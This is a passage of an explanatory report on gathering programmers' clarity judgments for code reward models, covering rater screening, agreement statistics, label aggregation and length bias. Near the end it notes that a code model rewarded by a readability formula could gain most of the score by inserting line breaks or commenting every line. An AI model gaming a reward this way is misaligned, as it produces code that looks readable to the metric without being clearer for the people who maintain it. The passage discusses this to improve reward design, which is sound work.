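| Rating of how hard the method was to understand | 0.50 |
| Time spent reading before the questions | 0.50 |
| Time taken to choose the task rating | 0.18 |
| Time to answer the syntax question | −0.21 |
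| Correct answers to the syntax question | −0.37 |

The measure in the fifth row is the closest to a clarity judgment, but it is a mediocre predictor of the engineers' ranking. A tau of 0.50 means that the students' average rating and the engineers' ranking put 21 of the 28 pairs in the same order and 7 in the opposite order. A developer who turned those ratings into preference pairs would mislabel a quarter of them by the engineers' standard. Ordering the methods by how long the students took to predict the output would match the engineers on 26 pairs. Arvan and colleagues call the correlations for ratings weak in one place and moderate in another. Only the five strongest of the 14 measures reached statistical significance, and the rating of the method was not among them.

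The 0.50 figure also overstates the correlation to expect from a single rater, since it comes from the average of 44 people. Correlations for individual students were lower and more variable. A preference dataset usually has one to five raters per pair.

The study can't establish that students judge clarity badly. The students gave quick scores on a five-point scale, one method at a time, while the engineers wrote about each of the eight methods, compared them all side by side, and then debated the order. Either the raters' experience or the form of the question could explain the gap between the groups. Separating the two explanations would require giving the engineers the quick scale or asking the students for a ranking. Arvan and colleagues decided against testing both groups on the same measures, because agreement between the groups would not show that a measure was valid.

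The five engineers ranked the methods by reading them, and none had to fix or extend any. If experienced engineers misjudge which code is hard to change, a measure that matches their ranking will be wrong in the same way. The strong result for output prediction shows that students' times agree with engineers' considered opinions, but it doesn't show that either one predicts maintenance effort.

Eight methods is also a very small sample. Reversing a single pair changes tau by 0.07, so 0.50 and 0.64 differ by only two reversed pairs. The broad order of the measures is more reliable than this suggests, because it held when the researchers combined the engineers' rankings in other ways, used each engineer's ranking separately, or compared the two universities.

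For reward models, the study's most serious limit is that its eight methods do different jobs, so the ranking, like Buse and Weimer's scores, doesn't separate the difficulty of the problem from the clarity of the code. No participant compared two versions of the same method, and students might do better or worse at that.

Arvan and colleagues conclude that researchers can keep using students if they time how long the students take to answer questions about what the code outputs. A developer could use the same method to collect preference data, but each version of the code would need its own group of readers, because someone who has just worked out what Version A returns already knows what Version B should return.

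### Early-career developers and problematic classes

Early-career professionals fall between the two groups. In *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability*, Esposito, Janes and colleagues (2023) asked 216 developers at Finnish software companies, with one to four years of experience, to inspect 12 Java classes from open-source projects. The developers rated how easy each class was to understand, from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy), and said whether it had a design, style or other problem. To establish the correct answers, the researchers and a senior Java developer had examined the classes and agreed that ten of the 12 had problems.

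When the developers reported a problem, they were nearly always right, with an average precision of about 0.97. But 10 of the 12 classes had a problem, so a developer who answered at random would have been right about 83% of the time. Average recall, the share of problematic classes that a developer identified, was only 0.6. The Matthews correlation coefficient, a combined measure that is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing, averaged 0.3, and some developers scored below zero.

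The developers didn't agree with one another much either. Depending on the class, between 49% and 67% of their yes-or-no answers matched, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, averaged in the range that Esposito and colleagues label poor. Opinions on understandability varied just as widely. For one class with duplicated code, 22 developers chose "very hard" and 23 chose "very easy".

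Another class with duplicated code shows why the wording of the question matters for such raters. Of the 195 who rated its understandability, 132 found it easy or very easy to understand, and only 38% of the developers reported a problem. Duplicated code can be simple to read but cause trouble later, when a programmer corrects one copy and forgets the other. A rater who has rarely had to fix the resulting errors may not think of that risk.

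Still, Esposito and colleagues had no senior developers in the comparison, so they can't show that experience would have helped. The five engineers in round 1 of the Delphi study disagreed a good deal too. The answers treated as correct were the opinion of a few experts, and the official fault of one class was a "minor code smell", which reasonable people can overlook or dismiss.

### Checking that raters can program

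Reward model developers who need thousands of judgments will probably recruit online, where some applicants can't program at all. For one survey, the platform Qualtrics supplied 129 people who said they had programming skill, but only 33 could say what a few lines of simplified code would print. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) recount this case in *Do you really code?* and look for quick questions that programmers answer easily and others can't.

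They wrote 16 multiple-choice questions and tried them on 50 known programmers (computer science students and professionals) and 100 people who mostly weren't programmers. They then tested 52 workers from the platform Clickworker who listed programming in their profiles. Of these, 42% scored below the weakest of the 50 known programmers, and seven admitted at the end that they don't program. Some may have misunderstood the term, since people who write spreadsheet formulas or edit websites can honestly consider that programming.

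In the last, adversarial test, Danilova and colleagues told 47 Clickworkers who did not claim programming skill to pose as programmers, and paid them two euros for every correct answer. The table gives the percentage of each group that answered correctly for the six questions the researchers recommended.

| Question | Known programmers | Non-programmers | Clickworkers who claimed skill | Non-programmers paid to pass |
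|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which website do you use most for programming help? | 100 | 6 | 58 | 62 |
| What does a compiler do? | 100 | 33 | 79 | 77 |
| What is a recursive function? | 100 | 30 | 79 | 77 |
| Which value suits a Boolean? | 100 | 25 | 79 | 77 |
| What is this function's parameter? | 100 | 13 | 63 | 28 |
| What does this code return? | 94 | 7 | 46 | 26 |

Offering money more than doubled the success rate on the definition questions, because people looked up the answers. Time limits partly fixed this. A 30-second limit on the recursion question cut the number of impostors who passed from 36 of 47 to 8, but it also excluded 4 of the 50 real programmers. The two questions that required reading code remained effective without a limit.

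These tests predate ChatGPT, which can answer any of the six questions for a non-programmer in seconds. Alami, Zahedi and Ernst (2024), in *Are You a Real Software Engineer?*, abandoned this kind of screening for that reason. They recruited on Prolific, a platform many academics use, and screened applicants by reading their written answers themselves, at most 50 a day. In their first two studies, 436 of 914 applicants and 480 of 1,000 qualified, about 48% each time. In the third, they asked applicants to write a short function, explain three kinds of testing and describe a project they had contributed to, and warned them that an AI detector would check the answers.

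This time 197 of 200 applicants qualified. Alami and colleagues think the warning deterred unqualified people, since 30% of people dropped out before finishing. That may be right, but the detector was ChatGPT, and a chatbot can write a function that reverses a string as easily as a programmer can. The high pass rate could also mean that the test had stopped catching unqualified applicants.

Reports on recruiting programmers through Prolific are mixed. Russo (2022), in *Recruiting Software Engineers on Prolific*, praises the speed of recruitment and the control researchers have over who takes part. *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific* (2022) is less favourable, reporting that only 27% of the people who claimed to program in Node.js met the researchers' criteria. Both accounts fit a platform that has plenty of programmers but, as Alami and colleagues point out, does not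 verify the skills people claim.

### Experience and knowledge of the code

Someone who passes such a test can program, but may still be a poor judge of clarity. Developers usually look to years of experience for that, which is a rougher measure than it seems. Danilova and colleagues cite a study of professional Java developers in which experience and skill were most closely related in the first year and unrelated after about four. Feitelson's explanation is that routine work stops improving people's skills. He considers three to five years of professional work enough to call someone experienced, and a stricter threshold would exclude many candidates for little benefit. In the student experiment, years of Java did not predict correct answers, but students who rated themselves above their classmates, or who had more practice with object-oriented code, did somewhat better.

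Knowledge of the particular code may matter more. Feitelson separates technical knowledge, such as knowing the programming language and its conventions, from knowledge of the program's subject. Arvan and colleagues tested students on concepts behind the eight methods, such as trigonometry, and those who knew more described the methods more accurately. Fluency in English can also matter, because variable names are usually English words. Feitelson describes an experiment in Germany that excluded 63 of 135 participants for reasons that included weak English, too little experience with C# and admitting that they had not worked conscientiously.

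Whether raters should know the codebase is harder to decide. A maintainer can see that a patch ignores the project's conventions, as METR's reviewers did, while an outsider can't. But a maintainer may also find obscure code clear because they remember what it is for. If newcomers will work on the code, their confusion is useful evidence that a panel of only insiders would miss.

### Raters who use AI tools

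Screening at the start does not stop a qualified rater from using a chatbot to do the work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people online about privacy and drones in mid-2025, recording copying, pasting and keystrokes. The proportion who seemed to have used a language model for a written answer ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another platform for paid online tasks, even though all participants had approval rates above 98%. The researchers could not confirm individual cases, and their respondents were members of the public who mostly had no reason to care about the topic. Programmers may behave differently, but some also use chatbots to answer surveys. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) includes evidence of this, such as pairs of respondents who told identical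 personal stories.

Chatbot use is harder to detect in clarity judgments than in written surveys, because a rater who pastes two functions into a chatbot and clicks on its choice leaves a label that looks like an honest one. The reward model would then learn the chatbot's preferences while the developer believes it reflects programmers' opinions. Several raters may also ask the same chatbot, and their agreement would make the data look less suspicious.

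A developer can ask raters for a brief written reason and examine it for signs of AI use, but software for detecting AI text is unreliable, especially on short answers. Xu and Malkin found copying and pasting a more useful sign of AI use, and a developer who shows the code on a web page can record when a rater copies it. Blocking copying and pasting is riskier, since the Mechanical Turk group that could not do it gave worse data. A polite request may be enough with better-motivated raters. None of the 50 people on Prolific whom Xu and Malkin asked to avoid AI appeared to use it, though few had done so without the request. A supervised room, which Arvan and colleagues used with their students, is the surest protection, but it is hard to extend to thousands of pairs.

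## How much programmers disagree, and what that does to the labels

Even if every rater can program and does the work without a chatbot, two of them may disagree about whether a function is clear. If the developer asks only one of them, the label in the training data depends on which one. Developers can ask several raters instead, but how many they need and how they should combine the answers depend on how often programmers disagree and why.

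### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree on most snippets largely by chance. Suppose raters label snippets as readable or unreadable, and 75% of all labels are "readable". Two raters who ignored the code and assigned labels at random in those proportions would both say "readable" 56% of the time and both say "unreadable" 6% of the time, so they would agree on about 62.5% of snippets. Raters who agree on 68% are therefore doing little better than guessing.

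Chance-corrected statistics show how much of the possible improvement over guessing the raters achieved:

```
corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Here the result is (0.68 − 0.625) / 0.375, or about 0.15, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa applies this formula to two raters. Krippendorff's alpha (α) extends the idea to any number of raters, even when some snippets have more ratings than others. On a five-point scale, it can also treat a 1 and a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 and a 5.

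Researchers describe ranges of α in words, but the boundaries are conventions. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses "weak" for 0.10 to 0.20, "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. Its human judges followed written guidelines to rate short summaries of code. Their agreement (α) was 0.69 to 0.81 on whether a summary covered the right content, but only 0.56 to 0.62 on whether it was fluent and understandable. These figures show how much guided raters can agree about a quality similar to code clarity, but agreement about code may differ because these judges were rating English.

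For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between snippets and not from differences between the people rating them:

```
ICC = variance between snippets / (variance between snippets + variance among ratings of the same snippet)
```

If the snippets' typical scores have a variance of 0.4, and individual ratings of a snippet vary around its typical score with a variance of 0.8, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.33. If ten people rate each snippet and the developer averages their ratings, the second variance falls to 0.08 and the ICC rises to 0.83. The raters and the code are the same in both cases, so an ICC is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it describes one rater or an average.

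Both statistics also depend on which snippets are rated. If all the snippets are about equally clear, small differences of opinion make up most of the variation, and α and the ICC fall towards zero even though the raters are judging as well as before.

### Two studies at JetBrains

Researchers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, measured agreement on readability twice and got results that look incompatible.

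The first study, *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2024), examined whether existing readability metrics could guide the training of code-writing models. The researchers needed human judgments to compare the metrics with. They suspected that raters in earlier studies had lacked a shared idea of readability, so they first interviewed 15 Java developers. Each developer looked at three snippets at a time, picked the two most alike and explained how the third differed. Three experts merged the resulting 123 contrasts into 12 aspects of code, including structure, naming, nesting and unexplained numbers.

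ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo wrote the snippets for the main survey as solutions to programming puzzles. Sergeyuk and colleagues kept 120 that made sense, ran and fitted into 50 lines. In the survey, 390 Java programmers judged an average of seven snippets each. They scored each snippet on the 12 aspects, using five-point scales, and then said whether the code was readable, yes or no. The researchers hoped that scoring the aspects first would make everyone judge the same thing.

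Agreement was still close to chance, with an α of 0.14. It rose with experience, from 0.04 among beginners to 0.10 among intermediate programmers and 0.16 among advanced ones. About half the programmers rated themselves advanced, but agreement within that group was still in the "weak" band.

The choice of code probably explains part of this result. The snippets were short, working solutions by a single model, and the majority considered most of them readable. Including some very unreadable code would have raised α even if every rater kept the same standards. But reward-model raters face a similar situation, because they compare programs that one model wrote for the same prompt, and those may differ little in quality.

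Sergeyuk and colleagues then gave each snippet the majority's label. They discarded 11 snippets with nearly even votes, which left 93 readable and 16 unreadable ones, and compared these labels with four automatic readability models. The Matthews correlation (0 is no better than guessing) was 0.325 for Scalabrino's model and between −0.04 and 0.04 for the other three. One of those three classified 118 of the 120 snippets as readable, so its labels matched the programmers' on more than 80% of the labelled snippets. It scored near zero because it missed all the unreadable ones.

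In the second study, *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), ten Java developers from one company, all with similar experience, rated 30 snippets on a five-point scale. The ICC for readability was 0.78. This result alone does not establish that developers with the same background agree well, or that the first survey simply mixed too many kinds of programmer.

### One rater or ten

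That conclusion follows only if 0.78 describes a single rater. The researchers do not specify whether it does or whether it describes the average of all ten. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much this matters. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is

```
reliability of k raters = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
```

If 0.78 is the reliability of the ten-person average, one rater's reliability is only about 0.26. If 0.78 is one rater's reliability, the average of ten would have a reliability of about 0.97, which is very high for a subjective question.

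The first reading would largely reconcile the two studies. The 390 programmers each gave about seven ratings, spread over 120 snippets, so each snippet got roughly 23. For a yes-or-no answer, α is close to the reliability of one rater, and the formula converts an α of 0.14 into a reliability of about 0.79 for the average of 23 people. Both studies would then show that individual programmers agree weakly but that a group's average opinion is fairly stable.

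Random noise in the labels could lower the automatic models' scores, but a model that captured the programmers' shared opinion perfectly should still correlate with such averages at about 0.89, the square root of the 0.79 above. Reducing the answers to yes or no, with few unreadable snippets, lowers that maximum somewhat, but probably not enough to explain correlations near zero.

Developers can rearrange the formula to find how many raters they need for a target reliability, here called R:

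```
number of raters = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))
```

The table gives the number of raters needed for a reliability of 0.8, a common target.

| Reliability of one rater | Where the figure comes from | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Beginners in the first JetBrains study | 96 |
| 0.14 | All 390 programmers | 25 |
| 0.16 | Advanced programmers | 21 |
| 0.26 | Second study, if 0.78 describes the average of ten | 12 |
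| 0.50 | Hypothetical | 4 |
| 0.78 | Second study, if 0.78 describes one rater | 2 |

Whether a developer needs 2 raters or 12 depends on which kind of ICC the second study used, which is not specified. That difference could decide whether the developer can afford the project. Developers who plan to rely on a published ICC should check which kind it is, or run a small trial with their own raters.

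The formula treats raters as interchangeable and their errors as independent. If all the raters share a bias, such as a liking for familiar-looking code, the average of a hundred ratings will be very reliable but still biased.

### The older ratings, compared student by student

Buse and Weimer's rank correlation of 0.55, the best-known figure for agreement on readability, measures how well each student agreed with the average of all 120. It doesn't measure how well two students agreed with each other.

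In *Agreement between code readability ratings given by students*, a 2012 post on his blog Shape of Code, Derek Jones calculated how much students agreed within each year of study. He left out the postgraduates because there were so few. The average rank correlation between two students was about 0.20 in the first year, 0.34 in the second and 0.37 in the third and fourth years combined. The values of α for the same groups were about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.33. The first-year α matches the figure for the 390 programmers in the JetBrains survey, though the snippets and the form of the question were different.

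Jones's results are compatible with the original 0.55. A rater's correlation with the shared opinion is roughly the square root of the correlation between two raters, so 0.55 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30 between two students. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the average of 120 students' ratings a reliability of about 0.98. Buse and Weimer argued that averaging keeps the common factors in the judgments and removes most of the personal preference, and this high reliability supports their argument for their own dataset. With three ratings per snippet from similar people, the average would have a reliability of only 0.56.

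Jones also ranked the 100 snippets by each year group's combined opinion. The second-year ranking and the combined third- and fourth-year ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.82, while the first-year ranking had taus of 0.63 and 0.66 with the other two. First-year students may judge code differently, but their ranking is also noisier because only 17 of them took part and they agreed weakly with each other.

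Agreement rose with experience in both Jones's analysis and the first JetBrains study. Jones thought professionals might have settled opinions and suggested repeating the experiment with them to see whether they converge. Buse and Weimer's own breakdown gives some reason to doubt that they would, because the trend reversed among the ten graduate students. Buse and Weimer suspected that graduate students have more varied backgrounds or more sophisticated opinions. People who learn more about code may come to agree on what is bad but disagree more about what is best.

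### Professionals rating whole classes

Professionals who see more code still disagree. Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner (2020), in *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset*, recruited 70 software analysts, researchers and developers, including people from Airbus, BMW and Facebook, to judge Java classes from five open-source and four commercial projects. They responded to five statements about each class: that it is easy to read, that its meaning is clear, that it is complex, that it should be split up, and that it is maintainable overall. The four-point scale ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no middle option.

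The experts submitted 1,976 ratings, and 519 classes received the three valid ratings the researchers required. The experts' overall maintainability ratings correlated most strongly with their answers about the code's meaning (0.80) and somewhat less with their answers about ease of reading (0.72). By the definitions used here, these raters' idea of maintainable code was closer to understandability than to readability.

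Schnappinger and colleagues compared all 2,872 pairs of ratings of the same class. In 73.4% of them, the experts differed on at least one of the five statements. Matching on all five is a strict test. If two experts had a 75% chance of matching on each statement, independently of the others, they would match on all five only 24% of the time. The total difference across the statements is more informative. It was above five points in 17.2% of pairs, an average of more than one point per statement. These percentages aren't corrected for chance, so they can't be compared with the JetBrains values of α.

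In the most striking example, one expert answered 1, 1, 3, 4, 1 and another answered 4, 3, 1, 1, 4, nearly the reverse. The class had good documentation but uninformative variable names, and its methods ranged from simple to complex. Each expert could defend their answers by pointing to different parts of the file. In 24 other cases, two experts gave identical answers on the four specific statements and still disagreed about overall maintainability. Carelessness may explain some of these cases, but the experts may also have weighed the same observations differently.

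Programmers who share a workplace seem to agree more. Among colleagues at one company, only 9.9% of pairs differed by more than five points. The researchers suggest that personal preferences or knowledge of a particular industry could explain the gap, and they found no similar effect in other groups of users. This fits the idea that the ten JetBrains developers agreed partly because they worked at the same company, but the evidence is weak, with only one company in each study.

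### Raters who contradict themselves

Two people can disagree because they like different code or because each answers somewhat at random. Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, found signs of randomness while trying to predict how readable a particular person would find a snippet. They used ratings from Buse and Weimer's 120 students and Scalabrino's nine, and grouped them into three labels: unreadable (1 or 2), neutral (3) and readable (4 or 5).

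Vitale and colleagues first tested generalist models, which give a snippet the same label whoever is reading it. One was Scalabrino's readability metric, retrained on the other students' most common labels, and another was GPT-4o, simply asked to label the code. They also computed the score of an ideal generalist that always gives the most common label. They report that generalist models matched 64% of individual labels in the nine students' ratings and 47% in Buse and Weimer's data. These are probably the ideal generalist's scores, because the best real model reached only 58% on the students' ratings. If so, even a model that always gives the most common label would contradict about half of the individual labels in Buse and Weimer's data. A reward model that gives each program one score has the same limitation.

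Vitale and colleagues personalised GPT-4o by giving it three snippets that the rater had already labelled. They chose the three at random, by how much other raters disagreed about them, or (as an unrealistic best case) so that each label appeared once. None of these versions beat Scalabrino's metric. On the nine students' data, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.38 for all three versions and 0.39 for the metric. On Buse and Weimer's data, the difference was larger for the "unreadable" label, where the best version scored 0.23 and the metric 0.47.

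These results don't show that taste is unpredictable. A model can learn little about a person's taste from three examples, and the metric, unlike GPT-4o, had learned from everyone else's ratings. A personalised model that started from the shared opinion and adjusted it for each person might do better. Vitale and colleagues similarly suggest training the language model on the general ratings before giving it individual examples.

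They looked for another explanation in the ratings themselves. From each dataset they drew 384 pairs of snippets and attached the labels that one randomly chosen student had given to both. Two researchers independently judged whether any rational reason could explain the student's two labels, even one they didn't share. For example, if a student preferred the snippet with less descriptive names, the pair still counted as consistent because the names differed. A third researcher settled disagreements. They found contradictions in 121 pairs (32%) from Buse and Weimer's data and 90 pairs (23%) from Scalabrino's.

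This method is indirect. A researcher may miss a reason that the student had, and the two judges initially disagreed on 6% of pairs in the first dataset and 15% in the second. Some contradictions are also minor. In the published example, a student called one snippet neutral and a similar one readable, which could be a difference of one point on the original scale. A better test would show raters the same snippet twice, which Jones points out Buse and Weimer did not do. But if even half of these contradictions are real, many individual ratings are partly random, and a model trained on them to predict one person's taste will learn some of the randomness too.

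### Noise or taste

How much a second or third rater improves a label depends on why raters disagree. Suppose two raters each choose between two versions of a function, and they agree on 65% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so their agreement corrected for chance is 0.30, about the level of Buse and Weimer's students.

Assume first that one version of each pair really is clearer to everybody and that raters sometimes misjudge, each independently of the others. If a rater is right with probability p, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

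```
p² + (1 − p)² = 0.65, so p = 0.77
```

A single label is then right about 77% of the time. A majority of three raters is right about 87% of the time (all three are right 46% of the time, and exactly two are right 41%). A majority of five is right about 92% of the time.

Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes. For the power-of-two check, 77% of programmers firmly prefer the loop in Version B, and the 23% who know the binary trick firmly prefer Version A. Two randomly chosen raters again agree 65% of the time, and a majority of three again picks Version B about 87% of the time. But Version A is the right answer for the 23%, so no single label can match more than 77% of programmers, however many raters the developer hires.

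Agreement of 65% can also come from pairs that have no better version. If all raters agree on 30% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, overall agreement is still 65%. Adding raters then doesn't improve the labels, because the clear pairs are already labeled correctly and the majority vote on the others is still random.

The developer can't separate these cases if each rater judges each pair only once, but asking the same people again a few days later would help. Raters who make mistakes would repeat their answer about 65% of the time, while raters with firm tastes would nearly always repeat it. If the raters waver only on certain pairs, those pairs are probably ties. Real raters no doubt do some of each. The contradictions that Vitale and colleagues found suggest noise, while the experts' agreement on every specific question but not on the overall verdict suggests taste.

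The first calculation also fails if raters make the same mistakes, for example because they consult the same chatbot. The formula will then overestimate their accuracy.

### Turning several answers into one label

The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote, which Sergeyuk and colleagues used. It is robust against an occasional bad answer, but it gives a 2–1 split and a unanimous vote the same label, so a reward model trained on these labels treats both as certain. If raters are noisy in the way described above, a unanimous vote of three is right about 98% of the time and a 2–1 vote about 77%.

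Averaging is the usual way to combine ratings. It keeps more information than a vote, and occasional contradictions mostly cancel out. For that reason, Vitale and colleagues think such noise does little harm to generalist models. But an average can hide divided opinion. Vitale and colleagues show a four-line snippet that some of Buse and Weimer's students scored 5 and others scored 1, perhaps because some liked its brevity and others disliked its missing indentation and cryptic names. If equal numbers gave each score, the average would be 3, the same as for a snippet that everyone found mediocre.

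Soft labels preserve the split. Instead of declaring a winner, the developer trains on the share s of raters who preferred the first program:

```
loss = −s × log(P) − (1 − s) × log(1 − P)
```

Here P is the probability that the reward model gives to the first program. Developers can get the same effect as soft labels by entering each rater's answer as a separate pair instead of combining the answers. A split vote then leads to a moderate gap between the scores, whereas a majority label would keep pushing them apart.

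If raters differ in taste, the raw share is a sensible target because it estimates the share of programmers who would prefer each version. If raters are noisy, the target should be the probability that the majority is right. For the raters in the example, that is 0.77 instead of 0.67 after a 2–1 vote and 0.98 instead of 1 after a unanimous one. The raw share is also a crude estimate with only three raters. If 77% of programmers prefer Version B, three randomly chosen raters will all choose it almost half the time, and the raw share for Version A will then be 0 instead of 0.23.

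Some researchers discard contested items. Sergeyuk and colleagues dropped 11 snippets, and HelpSteer2-Preference dropped about a third of its pairs. When raters are noisy, this removes many wrong labels. If developers keep only the pairs on which three such raters agree, about 98% of the labels will be right, but more than half of the pairs will be gone. This loss matters less when most contested pairs are ties, because a reward model learns little from ties. If raters differ in taste, however, the reward model never trains on the pairs that divide programmers, and it may learn to reward small stylistic differences too confidently. Discarding contested items from a test set also makes any reward model look more accurate than it is.

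Discarding the snippets that raters disagree on most does not produce strong agreement on the rest. When Jones repeated his analysis with only the snippets on which the students' ratings varied least, α rose only to about 0.23 for the first-year students, with 22% of the snippets kept, and to about 0.45 for the third and fourth years, with 62% kept.

The most elaborate approach estimates how reliable each rater is and weights their ratings accordingly. Schnappinger and colleagues used a method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene devised for doctors who give different diagnoses of the same patient. It starts with a rough weight for each rating and computes the most probable label for every class. From these labels it estimates how often each expert gives each wrong answer, then recomputes the labels with the new error rates, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The researchers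 gave a starting weight of zero to contradictory sets of answers, such as calling a class maintainable but also unreadable, incomprehensible and highly complex. They gave lower starting weights to ratings completed faster than average and discarded the very fastest.

The weights can let one accurate rater outvote two less accurate ones. In a simplified case with two possible labels, suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time prefer Version A, and one who is right 90% of the time prefers Version B. Each vote for A multiplies the odds in A's favour by 1.5, for a combined factor of 2.25, while the vote for B multiplies the odds in B's favour by 9. The probability that B is better is therefore 9 / (9 + 2.25), or 80%.

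Schnappinger and colleagues chose not to base the weights on job titles or years of experience, which are easy to fake and, according to their industrial partners, a poor guide to reliability. The alternative, Dawid and Skene's method, assumes that each class has one true label. It therefore treats a rater with a consistent minority taste as one who makes many errors, and gives that rater less weight. If the minority consists of a few experienced maintainers in a pool of novices, the method may ignore the opinions the developer most wants.

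For preference pairs, developers can build reliability directly into the Bradley–Terry formula by giving each rater a factor that multiplies the gap between the two scores:

```
P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^-(rater's factor × (a − b)))
```

When two programs' scores differ by 0.8, a rater with a factor of 1 prefers the higher-scoring program 69% of the time, and a rater with a factor of 2 prefers it 83% of the time. A rater with a factor of 0 answers at random. The formula also assumes that all raters share a single underlying order of preference. Where tastes differ, developers need separate scores for each group, such as newcomers and maintainers, and enough answers from each group to estimate them.

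All of these methods except majority vote and simple averaging need the individual answers, preferably with a code identifying each rater. Jones and Vitale's group could reanalyse old ratings because Buse and Weimer had published all 12,000 scores, not just the averages.

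## How length and comments pull the judgments

Length and comments are likely to bias raters in the same direction, because raters notice both before working out what the code does. Averaging their ratings cannot remove a bias they share. If raters favour commented code whether or not the comments help, the reward model will learn to favour it too. Reinforcement learning then makes the problem worse, because the code model can raise its score by commenting every line.

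### Length in the students' ratings

Buse and Weimer trained a classifier on one feature at a time to see which best predicted their students' ratings. The strongest predictor was the average number of identifiers (names of variables, functions and so on) per line. Average line length had 96% of that feature's predictive power, comments 33% and average identifier length 0%. Snippets with longer lines or more identifiers per line got lower ratings, and snippets with more blank lines got higher ones.

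Nearly all of their features are averages or maximums per line, because they wanted a metric that didn't depend on the size of the snippet. Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu (2011), in *A Simpler Model of Software Readability*, found that the metric depended on size anyway. For example, the number of comments per line correlates at 0.57 with the number of lines in the snippet, and the highest number of identifiers on any line correlates at 0.65 with the number of characters.

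They then compared the ratings directly with snippet size. The average rating correlated at 0.23 with the number of lines, −0.20 with characters and almost zero with words. Shorter snippets therefore weren't consistently rated higher. Every snippet has exactly three simple statements, so one with more lines usually has more blank lines, comments or headers, or spreads a statement over several lines. The students preferred the same amount of code with more space around it.

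A better predictor than any of these was Halstead volume, a measure from the 1970s of how much a reader has to take in:

```
V = N × log2(n)
```

N is the total number of operators and operands, which are roughly the actions in the code (such as "+" or a function call) and the things they act on, and n is the number of different ones. A snippet with 40 operators and operands, 16 of them different, has a volume of 40 × log₂ 16 = 160. Volume had a correlation of −0.64 with the average rating. Volume and the number of lines together explained about half of the variation in the average ratings and classified snippets better than all 25 of Buse and Weimer's features. Using only lines and characters, 63% of snippets were labelled correctly, against 75% with the 25 features.

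Posnett and colleagues also tried token entropy, which is high when a snippet's tokens (its names, numbers and symbols) are varied and low when a few of them keep recurring. It had a correlation of 0.62 with the ratings, but it is almost a mirror image of volume (−0.92) and predicted less well in its place. Their final formula therefore uses volume, the number of lines and byte entropy, which measures how varied the individual characters are and adds only a little accuracy:

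```
z = 8.87 − 0.033 × V + 0.40 × lines − 1.5 × byte entropy
P(more readable) = 1 / (1 + e^-z)
```

For an eight-line snippet with a volume of 160 and a byte entropy of 4.5, z is 0.04, and the formula gives the snippet a 51% chance of belonging to the more readable half of the scale. Adding ten operators and operands of the same 16 kinds raises the volume to 200 and lowers the probability to 22%. Adding three blank lines instead, with the entropy unchanged, raises the probability to 78%.

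Given the last result, a code model trained with such a formula as its reward could get most of the available score by adding line breaks. Buse and Weimer describe the same problem with their own metric. Blank lines predict high ratings, but inserting five of them after every line of code need not make it more readable. They suggest changing code as the metric recommends and asking people to rate it again, to separate the features that cause high ratings from those that merely accompany them.

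The formula also usually gives long functions a probability close to 0 or 1. Volume and the number of lines grow with the size of a function while the constant 8.87 stays the same, so z tends to end up far from zero. Posnett and colleagues saw this split when they applied the formula to Lucene, a Java search library. Buse and Weimer's metric classified every function longer than about 200 lines as less readable. Nobody had rated those functions, so neither result has been checked against human judgments. The students' ratings cover only snippets of 4 to 11 lines.

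### Choices between two layouts

The students rated snippets that did different jobs. Dos Santos and Gerosa (2018), in *Impacts of Coding Practices on Readability*, used something closer to preference pairs. They took 11 Java coding practices, most derived from Buse and Weimer's features, and built two versions of a snippet for each, one that followed the practice and one that broke it. Each of 62 people (55 American students and seven professionals at a Brazilian software company) saw ten random pairs and picked the more readable version in each.

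| Practice | Votes for following it | Votes for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Import a class instead of writing out its full name | 52 | 6 |
| Put only one statement on a line | 48 | 10 |
| Leave a blank line after a brace that opens or closes a block | 45 | 7 |
| Store a property in a variable instead of repeating a long chain | 45 | 9 |
| Keep lines within 80 characters | 44 | 15 |
| Use dictionary words in names | 42 | 12 |
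| Nest blocks at most three levels deep | 34 | 19 |
| Separate related instructions with blank lines | 28 | 28 |
| Store the parts of a long logical condition in variables | 21 | 34 |
| Indent by four spaces | 21 | 29 |
| Put an opening brace on the same line as its statement | 16 | 37 |

The first six results and the last are statistically significant. In three of these seven, the winning version spreads the same code over more lines, by putting one statement on each line, adding blank lines after braces, or giving an opening brace its own line. The most popular choice, importing a class, removes characters. These results fit Posnett's formula, in which more lines raise a snippet's score and more volume lowers it. Raters seem to dislike density more than length, at least in short snippets.

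Each practice had only one pair of snippets, so a different example might have produced a different vote. Votes on blank lines, for instance, depended on their placement. Raters strongly favoured them around braces but split evenly on them between instructions.

### Longer answers in chat data

Developers of chat assistants have long had the opposite problem. Raters often choose the longer of two answers, and assistants that learn from those choices become wordy. The preference is partly justified, because a longer answer can contain more correct information. But a rater who doesn't check the details may also take length as a sign of thoroughness.

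Clarity judgments could inherit this tendency if raters see the assistant's introduction and explanation along with the program. A rater might then credit the code with the clarity of the explanation, which a later maintainer will probably never read. Developers can prevent this by showing raters only the code that would go into the project. Raters of bare code may still prefer longer or shorter programs, so developers should measure the effect of length in their own data before correcting for it.

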